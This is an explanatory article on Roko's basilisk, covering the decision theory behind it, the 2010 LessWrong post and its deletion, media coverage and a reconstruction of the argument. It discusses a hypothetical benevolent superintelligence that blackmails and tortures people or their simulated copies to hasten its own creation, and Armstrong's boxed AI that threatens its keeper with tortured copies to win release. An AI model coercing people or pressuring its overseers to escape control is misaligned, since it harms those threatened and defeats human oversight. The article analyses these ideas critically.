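# Roko's basilisk and the claim that it has been used to raise money

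## The ideas the argument depends on

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a future artificial superintelligence might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help to bring it about. A user named Roko posted it on the forum LessWrong in July 2010. Critics have charged that the argument served to frighten people into giving money to the Singularity Institute, an AI research charity co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also founded LessWrong. Others answer that nobody has produced a case of the Institute doing this and that Roko did not want such an AI to be built. Since 2023, however, a few small projects have openly asked for money in the basilisk's name.

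The name comes from the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because according to Roko's reasoning, hearing the argument puts a person in danger. The AI does not exist yet, so it cannot speak to anyone, and by the time it could punish people, they would already have helped or not helped. Its threat could therefore work only on people who predict it. Writers on the subject call this an acausal threat because no message or other causal contact runs from the threatener to the victim.

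That sounds like a mistake on an everyday view of cause and effect. Whether it is one depends on a dispute in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The dispute began with a puzzle about two boxes.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Before the game, a predictor studied the player and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expected the player to take only that box. She has left by the time the player chooses. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give her a record of 99% accuracy.

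| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the player who takes both boxes ends up $1,000 ahead. Causal decision theory (CDT), which ranks acts by what they would cause, therefore recommends taking both. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The player's choice cannot change p, so taking both is better whatever p is. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, illustrates this by imagining that the opaque box has no back and that a friend who cannot signal to the player can see inside. Whatever the friend sees, the player would be richer taking both.

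The trouble with taking both boxes is that people who do so get less money on average. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, they average $11,000, while people who take one box average $990,000. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher average payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and a shrewd acquaintance could probably be that accurate.

Most causal decision theorists are unmoved by this. Their standard reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that the puzzle rewards irrationality. Some add that it would be sensible to train oneself beforehand to take one box, even though doing so would still be the wrong choice on the day. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the puzzle pays anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reason. It would reward irrationality if it paid people for using a silly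 method, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Philosophers have not settled the question, but causal decision theory is the most popular theory among those who work on it, so the basilisk depends on a less popular view.

### Playing against a copy

The prisoner's dilemma brings the puzzle closer to the basilisk, because it has a second agent in it. Two players, with no way to communicate, each choose to cooperate or defect. The LessWrong page on the basilisk uses these payoffs, with the first player's money listed first:

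| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | $10, $10 | $0, $15 |
| First player defects | $15, $0 | $1, $1 |

Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the first, with the same memories and habits of thought, in a separate room. A follower of CDT reasons that she cannot affect the copy's choice. Defecting pays her $15 instead of $10 if the copy cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if it defects, so she defects. The copy reasons the same way, and they each leave with $1.

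Someone who follows what LessWrong writers call a logical decision theory notices that two of the four outcomes in the table cannot happen, because she and her copy reason identically and will make the same choice. She is therefore choosing between $10 each and $1 each, so she cooperates. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the copy's move in place of the contents of the opaque box.

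Cooperating can be the better choice even when the players are not exact copies. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two players whose decisions match only 80% of the time. With the payoffs above, and assuming the match rate is the same for either move, cooperating is worth 0.8 × $10 = $8, and defecting is worth 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $15 = $3.80. Cooperating is worth more as long as the match rate is above 62.5%. The agent cooperates because the two decisions are linked, not out of kindness, so she defects against a player who does not share her way of deciding, such as a follower of CDT.

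A human and a superintelligence are nothing like copies of each other, so any link between them has to come from one modelling the other. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an accurate model is enough to link them. In Newcomb's problem, they say, the predictor in effect has a twin of the player in her head. They compare the predictor and the player to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other, and anyone who imagines one giving a different answer should imagine the other's answer changing too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

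Correlation alone does not count. If both calculators are pink, painting one green does not change the other's color. Suppose that smoking were harmless and that a hidden lesion both gave people a taste for cigarettes and caused cancer. Smokers would get cancer more often, but the lesion does not depend on a prediction of anyone's choice, so an agent who reasons as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend would smoke. The basilisk therefore requires more than a correlation between a person's inaction and a later punishment. Either the AI's decision has to depend on what people predicted about it, or people's decisions have to depend on an accurate picture of the AI.

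### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT). LessWrong's *Timeless decision theory* summarizes it as the rule that agents should decide as if they were determining the output of the abstract computation they carry out. Yudkowsky posted a one-sentence version and a list of the main components in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and the Singularity Institute published the full paper in 2010. A TDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and two TDT agents can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, provided each knows that the other follows TDT.

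The cryptographer Wei Dai grew tired of waiting for that paper and, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), assembled an alternative from forum discussions, which became updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai treats the world as a computer program that calls the agent's decision algorithm at various points, and the agent picks whichever output gives the best results over all the programs the world might be. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent does not first discard the possibilities that its observations have ruled out. In one of Dai's examples, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictions are reliable, an agent who starts with $100 and would pay ends up with $5,050 on average, while one who would refuse ends up with $100. So the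 UDT agent pays even after seeing heads, when paying can no longer earn it anything. An AI that punished people for what they had failed to do years earlier would be acting in much the same way, since it would carry out the punishment when it could no longer gain from doing so.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the version that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published in 2017, too late to have played any part in Roko's post. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. But a function's output is logically necessary, so asking what would happen if it were different is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory general account of such questions, and they call this FDT's main drawback compared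 with CDT. The problem is hardly noticeable in a puzzle that stipulates what depends on what, but there is no such stipulation about the relation between a forum reader in 2010 and a machine that nobody had designed.

### Precommitment, trade and blackmail

To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an act that one may later have no reason to perform. Ulysses did this when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Another example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift in return for $1,000, which she would have to withdraw from a cash machine in town. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. A follower of CDT knows that she will gain nothing by paying once she is safely in town, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her there. She would have welcomed any device that forced her to pay later.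 An FDT agent does not need one, because she will pay in town, as she would have wanted to bind herself to do, and the driver can tell.

A precommitment can influence someone only if that person knows about it. Yudkowsky discusses a game, taken from the philosopher Edward McClennen, in which the player who moves second scores 2 if both play in the usual self-interested way. He can raise that to 3 by binding himself to a more generous move, not counting whatever he gives up to bind himself, but only if his opponent knows about it. If he makes the resolution privately and the opponent plays as before, he scores 1, his worst possible score. The same applies to threats, so a future AI's private resolution to punish idlers could have influenced people in 2010 only if they had some way of knowing about it.

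Some of these arrangements are trades and some are blackmail. In a trade, both parties end up better off than if they had never dealt with each other. Without the lift, the hitchhiker would have died and the driver would have been $1,000 poorer, so the lift is a trade. In blackmail, the victim would have preferred no contact. If a man threatens to burn down a shop unless its owner pays him $1,000, she loses either the shop or the money, and she would have kept both if he had never walked in. The result can depend on when the comparison starts. If the driver had stolen the hitchhiker's car and abandoned her in the desert that morning, the same offer would be extortion.

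Blackmail depends heavily on precommitment. If the shopkeeper refuses to pay, the arsonist gains nothing by setting the fire and risks prison, so his threat is only as credible as his commitment to carry it out anyway. The basilisk's threat is also blackmail, because the people it threatens would be better off if the AI's decisions had nothing to do with them. Yudkowsky's view in 2010, which LessWrong reproduces, was that people should accept acausal trades and ignore acausal blackmail, though he admitted that nobody had yet proved this formally within TDT.

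### A benevolent AI with nobody above it

The AI in Roko's argument is supposed to be good. Its goal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed CEV as the goal for a superintelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not really help him. The same applies to Fred's deeper mistakes. If Fred plans to kill his neighbour Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is wrong and would later be horrified by it, then the killing is not part of what Fred wants in Yudkowsky's sense.

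The AI would act where these improved wishes agree across humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky wanted it to need much less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future. He wrote that the project was meant to help people rather than harm them, and that he might scrap the idea within a year. The paper doesn't mention punishing anyone. Roko combined the paper's goal with an acausal decision theory and asked whether an AI so committed to doing good might threaten people to exist sooner.

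Such an AI would also need the power to carry out its threats, and Roko used the word "singleton" for an AI with that power. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. His possible examples include a world republic, a dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. A singleton's victim has no court or rival power to turn to.

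The AI would also need a way to punish someone who died before it was built. In many retellings, it creates a simulated copy of the person and tortures the copy. Whether this should worry the original person depends on what a person is. Some people hold that a mind is a pattern of memory, character and thought, and that reproducing the pattern closely enough, whether in a brain or on a computer, reproduces the person. On that view, the copy's pain would be the original person's own pain, just as a toothache they have tomorrow would be.

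Another argument does not depend on any theory of identity. If an AI simulated someone's life in full detail, the simulated person would have the same experiences as the original, including that of deciding whether to help. Someone making that decision could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation, so she could not be sure that the punishment would fall on someone else. The argument assumes that a simulation can be conscious, which is disputed.

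Many people find none of this persuasive. They think a copy made after their death would be a different person who closely resembled them, and that its suffering would be terrible but not their own. Recreating a dead person would also be much harder than predicting one. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the predictor in Newcomb's problem might use notes on scratch paper instead of a simulation. Notes may be enough to predict somebody, but they cannot suffer. To build something that could suffer as a particular dead person, the AI would have to recover that person's mind in great detail from whatever traces remained. People still alive when the AI arrived would be easier to reach, and the argument does not need copies to apply to them.

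### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute in 2010

LessWrong was about a year and a half old when Roko posted. Yudkowsky had opened it in February 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a blog written mainly by him and the economist Robin Hanson. LessWrong's stated subject was how to reason better, but its readers also argued a great deal about AI and decision theory, largely because Yudkowsky did. Anyone with a few points of "karma", a score based on other users' votes, could publish there, so a post carried no endorsement from Yudkowsky, let alone from the charity.

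The charity was the Singularity Institute, which took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It worked on what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence that people could trust to pursue good ends on its own. Unlike the forum, the Institute had a direct use for money. Its 2004 paper on CEV describes a future in which the project has found the funding and people it needs and can set a superintelligence in motion.

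LessWrong and the Institute were legally and practically separate, but Yudkowsky founded both, and they probably shared some donors. James Miller, an economist who had given to the Institute, wrote in 2017 that LessWrong existed partly to persuade people to make considered charitable gifts, some of which Yudkowsky hoped would go to his organisation. There is nothing sinister in a charity's founder hoping that his readers will support it. But it does mean that the July 2010 post about an AI punishing people who had given too little appeared on Yudkowsky's site while his charity was asking for donations, and it used his decision theory and his proposed goal for the AI.

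## What Roko posted in 2010 and what happened next

In July 2010 Roko was a prolific and respected writer on LessWrong and an intern at the Singularity Institute, according to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*. RationalWiki is a volunteer-written website that mocks pseudoscience. Its editors are hostile to LessWrong, but their article preserves a good deal of material that LessWrong removed.

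Others had already discussed parts of Roko's argument. In February 2010 Stuart Armstrong posted a story on LessWrong about an AI shut in a box. The AI tells its keeper, Dave, that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect copies of him and torture each one for what will feel like a thousand years. Then it asks how sure he is that he is not one of the copies. In March Armstrong wrote about acausal blackmail, which Yudkowsky had described at a decision theory workshop run by the Institute.

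### The cost of giving

On 22 July Roko posted *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010), which complained that generous people suffer for their generosity. Markets pay people for doing things that others want, he argued, but nobody pays them for giving their money away. A woman who gives most of her income to an efficient charity may help billions of people by a tiny amount each, and they will never thank her. Meanwhile her friends, partner and children get less of her money and attention, and they punish her for it. Public choice theory, the economic study of politics, describes a similar imbalance, in which a small group with a lot at stake usually beats a large one whose members each have little at stake.

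Roko's evidence was mostly personal. Someone important in the movement to reduce existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, was under pressure from a partner to do less. Roko's family relationships had suffered, and his friends thought him weird. He added that people feel they are in a cult when they believe that the world is in grave danger and that only a select few understand this. He also cited experiments in which romantic cues made men spend more on conspicuous luxuries and made women more helpful in public but not in private, though he considered this only slight evidence.

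The post did reasonably well, with 35 points and 101 comments in the listing on LessWrong's *Psychology of Altruism*. Roko did not mention the Institute in it, though RationalWiki wrongly describes it as a post about how the Institute is the most important thing in the world. The Institute came up in the comments, where a reader asked why Yudkowsky needed a charity when he could have kept a day job and published his ideas online, as many scientists had done. Yudkowsky replied that he could not have done the writing while holding a job.

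### The passage about donors

Roko posted the sequel, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", on 23 July. He had complained in the first post that nobody gives people a selfish reason to donate, so in the sequel he imagined an AI that would do so.

In the central passage, which LessWrong reproduces, Roko discussed a "positive singularity", the arrival of a superintelligence that turns out well for humanity. Roko raised the "ominous possibility" that this superintelligence might have precommitted to "punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would donate more, which would make the good outcome more likely. Roko thought an AI pursuing coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might do this if it made its decisions acausally.

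An AI with good intentions could have a motive for such cruelty. In explaining the argument, RationalWiki's editors point out that more than 150,000 people die every day. An AI able to prevent those deaths would save about 55 million lives by arriving a year sooner. A strict utilitarian, who judges acts only by the total happiness and suffering they produce, might think this justified tormenting some lukewarm donors. Roko agreed that the torment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

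Read literally, the threat covered almost everyone who had heard of the problem. Roko had written the day before that he knew of nobody who gave 99.5% of their disposable income to any charity. But he also guessed that the AI might make life hell for only "the least generous half" of the people already working to reduce existential risk, while people who were ignoring the problem could look forward to "a world of fun and plenty". The two versions are inconsistent, but neither endangers a bystander who has never heard of existential risk. Half-hearted supporters have the most to fear. Somebody would have to explain Roko's argument to a bystander before it could frighten her.

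Roko wrote that a reader might decide to give even more to escape punishment, but that the AI would then be "even more likely to want to punish" a person who thought that way. An acausal threat can work only on people who predict it, and those who had thought hard about the AI had a better chance of modelling its reasoning. According to RationalWiki, some commenters complained that merely reading the post had put them in more danger. Others in the thread posted what RationalWiki's editors call extensive refutations.

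One commenter thought even one in a billion was too high an estimate of the chance of Roko's AI. Roko asked why the chance should be so small and said that 10^50 lives were at stake. On that count, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 10^48 lives, and a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so would still save an expected 10^39. Almost any probability is large enough to matter at that scale, so his reply did little to show that the AI was likely.

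### The lottery ticket

The "trick" in the title was meant to be a cheap way for the donor to meet her obligation. It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which everything that could happen does happen in some branch of reality. Yudkowsky had argued at length on LessWrong that this interpretation is correct. If it is, a person who buys a lottery ticket will win in some branch. Roko proposed buying a ticket after firmly committing to donate any winnings to AI research. In the winning branch the donor makes an enormous gift. In the others she loses the price of a ticket, but Roko thought she would still have kept her side of the acausal bargain. She could then spend the rest of her income on her family with a clear conscience, which is how the scheme solves the altruist's burden. The plan also involved acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches. When a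 commenter asked Roko whether he was actually doing all this, he answered "sure".

It is hard to see why the AI would accept this. If a $1 ticket has a one in 200 million chance of winning $100 million, the buyer gives an average of 50 cents across all the branches, half of what she would have given by donating the dollar. The AI supposedly demanded her entire disposable income. The scheme makes sense only if a single gift of $100 million does vastly more good than the same money spread across the branches, or if the AI gives credit for the commitment itself.

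Roko's advice to donors would have sent money to AI research, at least in the branches where they won, but his conclusion about the AI went against the Institute's plans. He wrote in the comments that it would be a good idea to replace CEV with a goal "that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". LessWrong's broader summary of his conclusion is that people should never build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian and pursues CEV. RationalWiki's editors nevertheless read the argument as promoting Yudkowsky's programme, and many later writers did the same.

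Roko does not seem to have revised that conclusion. In a 2020 tweet, the latest remark of his that RationalWiki records, he compared the basilisk to Pascal's Wager and said that the same objection defeats both. He was judging whether the argument works, so his 2010 comments remain the best evidence of what he meant by it.

### Yudkowsky's reply and the ban

Yudkowsky replied in the comments. He quoted Roko's report that one person at the Institute had worried about the idea "to the point of having terrible nightmares". He called Roko an idiot and wrote in capital letters that people must not think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because doing so was "THE ONLY POSSIBLE THING WHICH GIVES THEM A MOTIVE" to carry out the threat. He added that people should leave any worthwhile acausal trading to a Friendly AI, which would probably also act to cancel the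 effects of real blackmailers.

Yudkowsky wrote that he was banning the post because it could give people horrible nightmares and could give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail against anyone foolish enough to think about them in sufficient detail. He doubted that any such person knew the sufficient detail, and was not sure that he knew it himself. But he wrote that a person has to be really clever to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and he was dismayed that someone that clever could not keep quiet about it. In a closing note for baffled readers, he said Roko had potentially given superintelligences more reason to do "extremely evil things".

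According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours. He left a notice saying the original version had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He wrote that this would be reason enough to remove it even if everything in it were false, "which is hopefully the case". He told people to stop discussing the subject and said he would ban further comments on it. Roko left the site.

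Moderators kept removing references to the basilisk for years, not always openly. In December 2010, in the LessWrong thread *Best career models for doing research?*, a user described wondering why nobody had answered a comment about Roko's post. The comment's author could still see it, but nobody else could. "Even the people being censored don't know it", another user wrote, calling this creepy. Someone else doubted that the software was meant to work that way.

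The same month, a user protested the ban on discussing blackmail by threatening to make a catastrophe slightly more likely every time a moderator censored a post. The user planned to do this by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting some harmful regulation passed. Yudkowsky did not give in, and the user's post about the affair fell to a score of minus 75.

The ban ended in October 2015, a little over five years after it began. Rob Bensinger (2015) announced this to LessWrong users in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* and directed them to a new page about the argument. By then the ban had done a good deal of harm because it had hidden the objections along with the argument. Frightened people had trouble finding the replies, and LessWrong users who rejected the argument could not say so on their own site.

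### What Yudkowsky said in 2014

Yudkowsky gave a fuller explanation on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko out of shock and indignation. Roko believed he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture people who thought of it, and he had promptly posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky argued that, given what Roko believed, this was a terrible thing to do to readers, even if the idea was wrong.

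Yudkowsky denied ever having believed that an AI pursuing CEV would torture people for failing to help it. He said this was so obviously wrong to him that he had skipped over it and reacted to "the entire class of similar scenarios and variants", which he considered potentially dangerous. He feared that some unknown variant might survive the objections, and he saw no reason to leave the post up because he believed thinking about such variants could benefit nobody. In another Reddit comment, he put the probability of a Friendly AI torturing people who had not helped it at roughly zero and added, "nor did I ever say otherwise". He also called removing the post "a huge mistake".

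Critics find this hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2010. His original comment warns about giving superintelligences a motive to blackmail people, and he does not say in it that Roko's scenario is wrong. The word "hopefully" in the deletion notice is an odd choice for something obviously false. David Auerbach, writing in Slate in July 2014, concluded that Yudkowsky censored the basilisk because he thought the idea itself was dangerous, whether or not such an AI would ever exist. Some LessWrong users have complained that Yudkowsky's explanations changed from the danger of blackmail to the need to protect people who were easily upset.

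The critics are right that Yudkowsky thought in 2010 that some version of acausal blackmail might work. He more or less conceded this in 2014, when he said it was why he had deleted the post. It is still disputed whether he ever believed Roko's version, in which the AI is benevolent and the victims are stingy donors. His 2010 comment does not settle this, because it refers to "distant" blackmailers in general and never discusses what CEV would do. RationalWiki records him pointing out in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite demands, which fits his later account. He has admitted that he should have made it absolutely clear that he was not agreeing with Roko, and most of the confusion probably comes from that omission.

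A commenter under Bensinger's post suggested, more cynically, that Yudkowsky might have been trying to promote his website, since an intelligent man who wanted to suppress an idea would not shout about it in capitals. Another commenter replied that anger and haste were enough to explain his reaction. That seems more likely, because nobody in July 2010 had much reason to expect a deleted forum post to become famous, and the attention it brought LessWrong was mostly ridicule.

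### From a deleted post to a famous one

Early on, LessWrong users often called Roko's post "the Forbidden Post". One commenter on it compared the idea to the "basilisk" in *BLIT*, a 1988 short story by David Langford about an image that destroys the minds of people who see it. A user called cousin_it used the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, and by late 2012 noticeable numbers of people were searching for it on Google.

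RationalWiki did the most to spread the story. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to its article on LessWrong about an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it for everyone's sanity. "Yes they really do believe that", the editor wrote, based only on how the moderators had behaved. The passage grew into its own article, which was the main source of information about the affair for several years because LessWrong did not allow anyone to write a better one. Yudkowsky discussed the basilisk on Reddit about two and a half years after the original post, but he unhelpfully refused to explain some of his objections and tried to rename it "the Babyfucker".

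In June 2014 somebody posted an extract from RationalWiki's article on the community site MetaFilter, in a thread titled *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). Readers there had none of LessWrong's background, and most laughed at it. Within half an hour, one objected that a future AI might just as well punish people for helping to create it. Another joked that since LessWrong did not endorse the basilisk, there was no way to tell which organisation to donate to.

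Auerbach's Slate article came out a month later, on 17 July, under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In November the webcomic xkcd published a strip about the AI-box experiment, a game in which one player pretends to be an imprisoned AI and tries to talk the other into releasing it. The strip's hover text mentions Roko's basilisk. LessWrong users responded in a thread called *Todays xkcd* (2014), which drew 234 comments. Several commenters blamed Yudkowsky. One user, in a long and popular comment, said that he should have sounded amused instead of outraged, and offered him a draft apology.

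Moderators of a Reddit forum about xkcd removed Yudkowsky's twelve-paragraph reply to the strip, saying he had brought in a personal vendetta against RationalWiki, which nobody there had mentioned. They later restored an edited version. In the LessWrong thread, users also complained that he had thrown people out of LessWrong's Facebook group after they took part in discussions of the Slate article. He answered that he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, and that people mocking the basilisk were only some of them.

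Another user suggested that LessWrong should give up fighting the story and sell "little plush basilisks as a MIRI fundraiser". Several people said they would buy one. The suggestion was a joke about living down an embarrassment, and it did not use the basilisk to threaten people into donating.

As the story spread, people tended to leave out the donors. In a 2018 episode of the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer agrees to work on an AI because he expects future machines to punish people who did not help them. He doesn't mention disposable income or existential risk. The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video, and a joke about the name later brought her together with Elon Musk. Some outlets, including the popular science site IFLScience, did quote Roko's sentence about donors.

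### Who was frightened

The first evidence of distress is Roko's report that one person at the Institute had nightmares. The report is second-hand and comes from the man who was making the argument, but Roko worked there, and Yudkowsky, who was in a position to know, did not dispute it. A commenter under Bensinger's 2015 post described the person who had been "hideously upset" as a man of strong emotions who was prone to anxiety and obsession. According to Roko, this single case began before he published anything.

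The deletion notice was vaguer but broader, since it referred to damage to "at least some readers". Yudkowsky gave no number or names. He wrote the notice within hours of the post going up, so it is weak evidence about lasting harm.

In December 2010 Roko himself wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas", and that he had never come across the link that first led him to them. He was upset that a few careless moments could do a person so much potential harm, even allowing for the low probability, which he put at about one in 500. The basilisk was not his only complaint. A comment in the same careers thread, probably also by Roko, describes five years spent learning that people who try to help the world bear all the costs and capture almost none of the benefit. He had made the same complaint in July, the day before he posted about the AI.

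RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their article because distressed LessWrong readers were emailing them for help. They do not say how many, but they had little reason to invent this, and the article has a long section of advice for worried readers, including a suggestion that they see a therapist. The editors also report that in 2013 Michael Anissimov, who had been the Institute's advocacy director but had since left, wrote that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously.

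The only figures come from a 2016 survey in which LessWrong users and people who had moved on to related sites reported whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk.

| Answer | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Had felt anxious about it | 8.8% | 142 |
| Had felt anxious, but put it down to being a general worrier | 11.8% | 189 |
| Had never felt anxious about it | 79.4% | 1,275 |

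About a fifth of the 1,606 people who answered had felt some anxiety. They had chosen to take part, so the figure may not hold for the whole community, and the question didn't distinguish a moment's unease from months of dread. Still, 142 people is more than a few unusual cases, though it is far from widespread terror.

Journalists claimed more than this evidence supports. Auerbach described LessWrong's members as "freaked out" and wrote that at least some of them accepted every premise the basilisk needs. Bensinger complained that Auerbach never said how many members, if any, believed in it. The complaint was fair, because Auerbach's article relied on their being afraid. By 2021 LessWrong users were discussing an online encyclopedia's mention of "nervous breakdowns".

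The pseudonymous writer Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, denied most of this. Gwern wrote that only a few users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously, and that the people who were so sure about who was affected did not know any of those users. This is one well-informed member's impression, and it allows for a few real cases. Together with the survey, it suggests that the argument made a minority uneasy and badly frightened a small but unknown number of people.

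The best-documented case of someone seriously afraid of this kind of punishment involves a different argument. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, the central figure in a small group known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. Investigators have linked the group to several killings. The newspaper quoted LaSota's blog, where she described coming to believe that a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. Roko's argument involves a friendly AI that punishes people for doing too little, whereas LaSota feared that hostile AIs would punish her for doing too much. She would therefore appease them by no longer trying, and giving money to a charity like the Institute would make things worse.

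## The case that such a threat could work

Roko never set his argument out in steps, and people who retell it fill the gaps in different ways. The version that is hardest to dismiss has six premises:

1. People will build a benevolent superintelligence with the power to do more or less as it likes.
2. The AI will value having existed sooner, since it would have had more time to help people.
3. It will choose policies and not single acts. A policy is a rule that covers every case in advance, such as "punish whoever held back and leave everyone else alone".
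4. Some people who live before the AI can predict its policy.
5. The AI can identify the people who held back and punish them.
6. People who foresee the punishment will give more than they otherwise would.

If all of this is true, a policy of punishing people who held back would bring the AI into existence sooner. An AI that wanted to do as much good as possible would then adopt the policy, as long as the extra good outweighed the suffering of the people it punished.

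### What Roko assumed and what others added

Roko wrote about what might follow "if a positive singularity does occur", without claiming that anyone would build the AI. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* describes the AI as "hypothetical, but inevitable", but the threat does not require it to be inevitable. People only have to think the AI likely enough to worry about, and the worse the punishment would be, the less likely the AI has to seem.

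The idea that the AI wants to exist sooner is partly a repair to Roko's argument. In the passage that survives, Roko wrote that donations would "increase the chances of a positive singularity", but didn't say when it would happen. According to LessWrong's summary, he thought a highly moral AI would want people to create it as soon as possible, and RationalWiki gives the daily death toll as the reason. This version is easier to defend because an AI deciding whether to punish someone already knows that it exists. It has no obvious reason to care about a policy that made its existence more likely, unless it gives weight to histories in which nobody built it. If the policy changes only the date, the AI exists in every history it is comparing.

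Roko assumed that the AI would make its decisions acausally, and he wrote that it "may have precommitted" to punish people, which is an odd thing to say about a machine that does not exist yet. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a 2020 post on Freethought Blogs, calls "precommitment" a misnomer here, because an agent following timeless decision theory (TDT) could make the commitment after the event it wanted to influence. Describing the AI's behavior as a policy avoids the puzzle. If the AI's program settles how it will treat people who held back, it has that policy from the moment it first runs and never has to make a promise.

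Roko also thought that people could predict the AI by simulating its source code in their heads, although no such code existed. A weaker version of the premise requires only that people foresee whether the AI punishes those who held back. A burglar can know that a dog bites without understanding its mind, but he has evidence, such as its bark or a sign on the gate. A lucky guess about the AI would not be enough, because the AI gains from its policy only if people's expectations depend on what the policy really is.

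Retellings have changed the punishment more than any other part of the basilisk. According to RationalWiki, Roko's post suggested that the AI might simulate people first to predict their behaviour and then to punish them for it. He did not use Stuart Armstrong's idea that the person making the decision might already be one of the simulations. Others, including a commenter under *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, have since added that idea to the basilisk.

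Another commenter there noticed that punishing copies of the dead fits badly with the AI's reason for hurrying. If the AI can accurately recreate people who died before it arrived, it can bring back everyone it was too late to save, and the delay has done far less harm than the argument assumes. If it can't, any copy it tortures is a different person with the victim's name. The objection is good but incomplete, since the dead would still have suffered while they waited and a real catastrophe might leave no AI to revive them. The AI could avoid the problem by threatening only people who are still alive when it arrives, and bank records would show what they had given. RationalWiki's editors report that some LessWrong users took the idea of being recreated seriously enough to try to work out how to erase the evidence from which an AI could rebuild them.

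Roko expected readers to object that nobody could take the threat seriously enough to be motivated by it, and he answered by citing the nightmares of the person at the Singularity Institute. Those nightmares are evidence of fear, but frightened people don't always give money. A commenter named Gerard, whom Rob Bensinger quotes in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, thought that threats of torture would be more likely to send a mob with pitchforks to the Institute's gates. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks". Although he was the first person to publish the argument, it did not make him want to help build the AI.

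### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's page on the basilisk gives an example that assumes perfect prediction. Alice lives before Bob and they never meet, but each knows the other's source code, the program that determines what that person does. Both follow TDT or updateless decision theory (UDT). Bob's program makes him do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not.

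Alice can work this out before Bob exists. She goes through his program twice, once assuming that she leaves the money and once assuming that she doesn't, to see what he would do in each case. Bob does not have to send her a demand. If she is certain that he will exist one day and cares about what he will do, knowing his program seems to force her to pay.

The result is different if Bob follows causal decision theory (CDT). When his turn comes, he will consider what punishing Alice would cause. She made her decision long ago, so punishing her would take effort and gain him nothing. Alice can see this in his program, so she keeps her money. Bob might be much better off if she feared him, but she doesn't because she knows he would not punish her.

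A Bob who follows TDT or UDT reasons that when Alice modelled him, she was in effect running his program, so the Bob in her model made the same choice he makes now. If he doesn't punish her for keeping the money, she foresaw that and had no reason to pay. If he does punish her, she foresaw the punishment. Bob therefore treats himself as choosing what Alice foresaw, much as a player facing her own copy in the prisoner's dilemma treats herself as choosing both moves. Punishing looks like the better choice, because an Alice who foresees it will pay.

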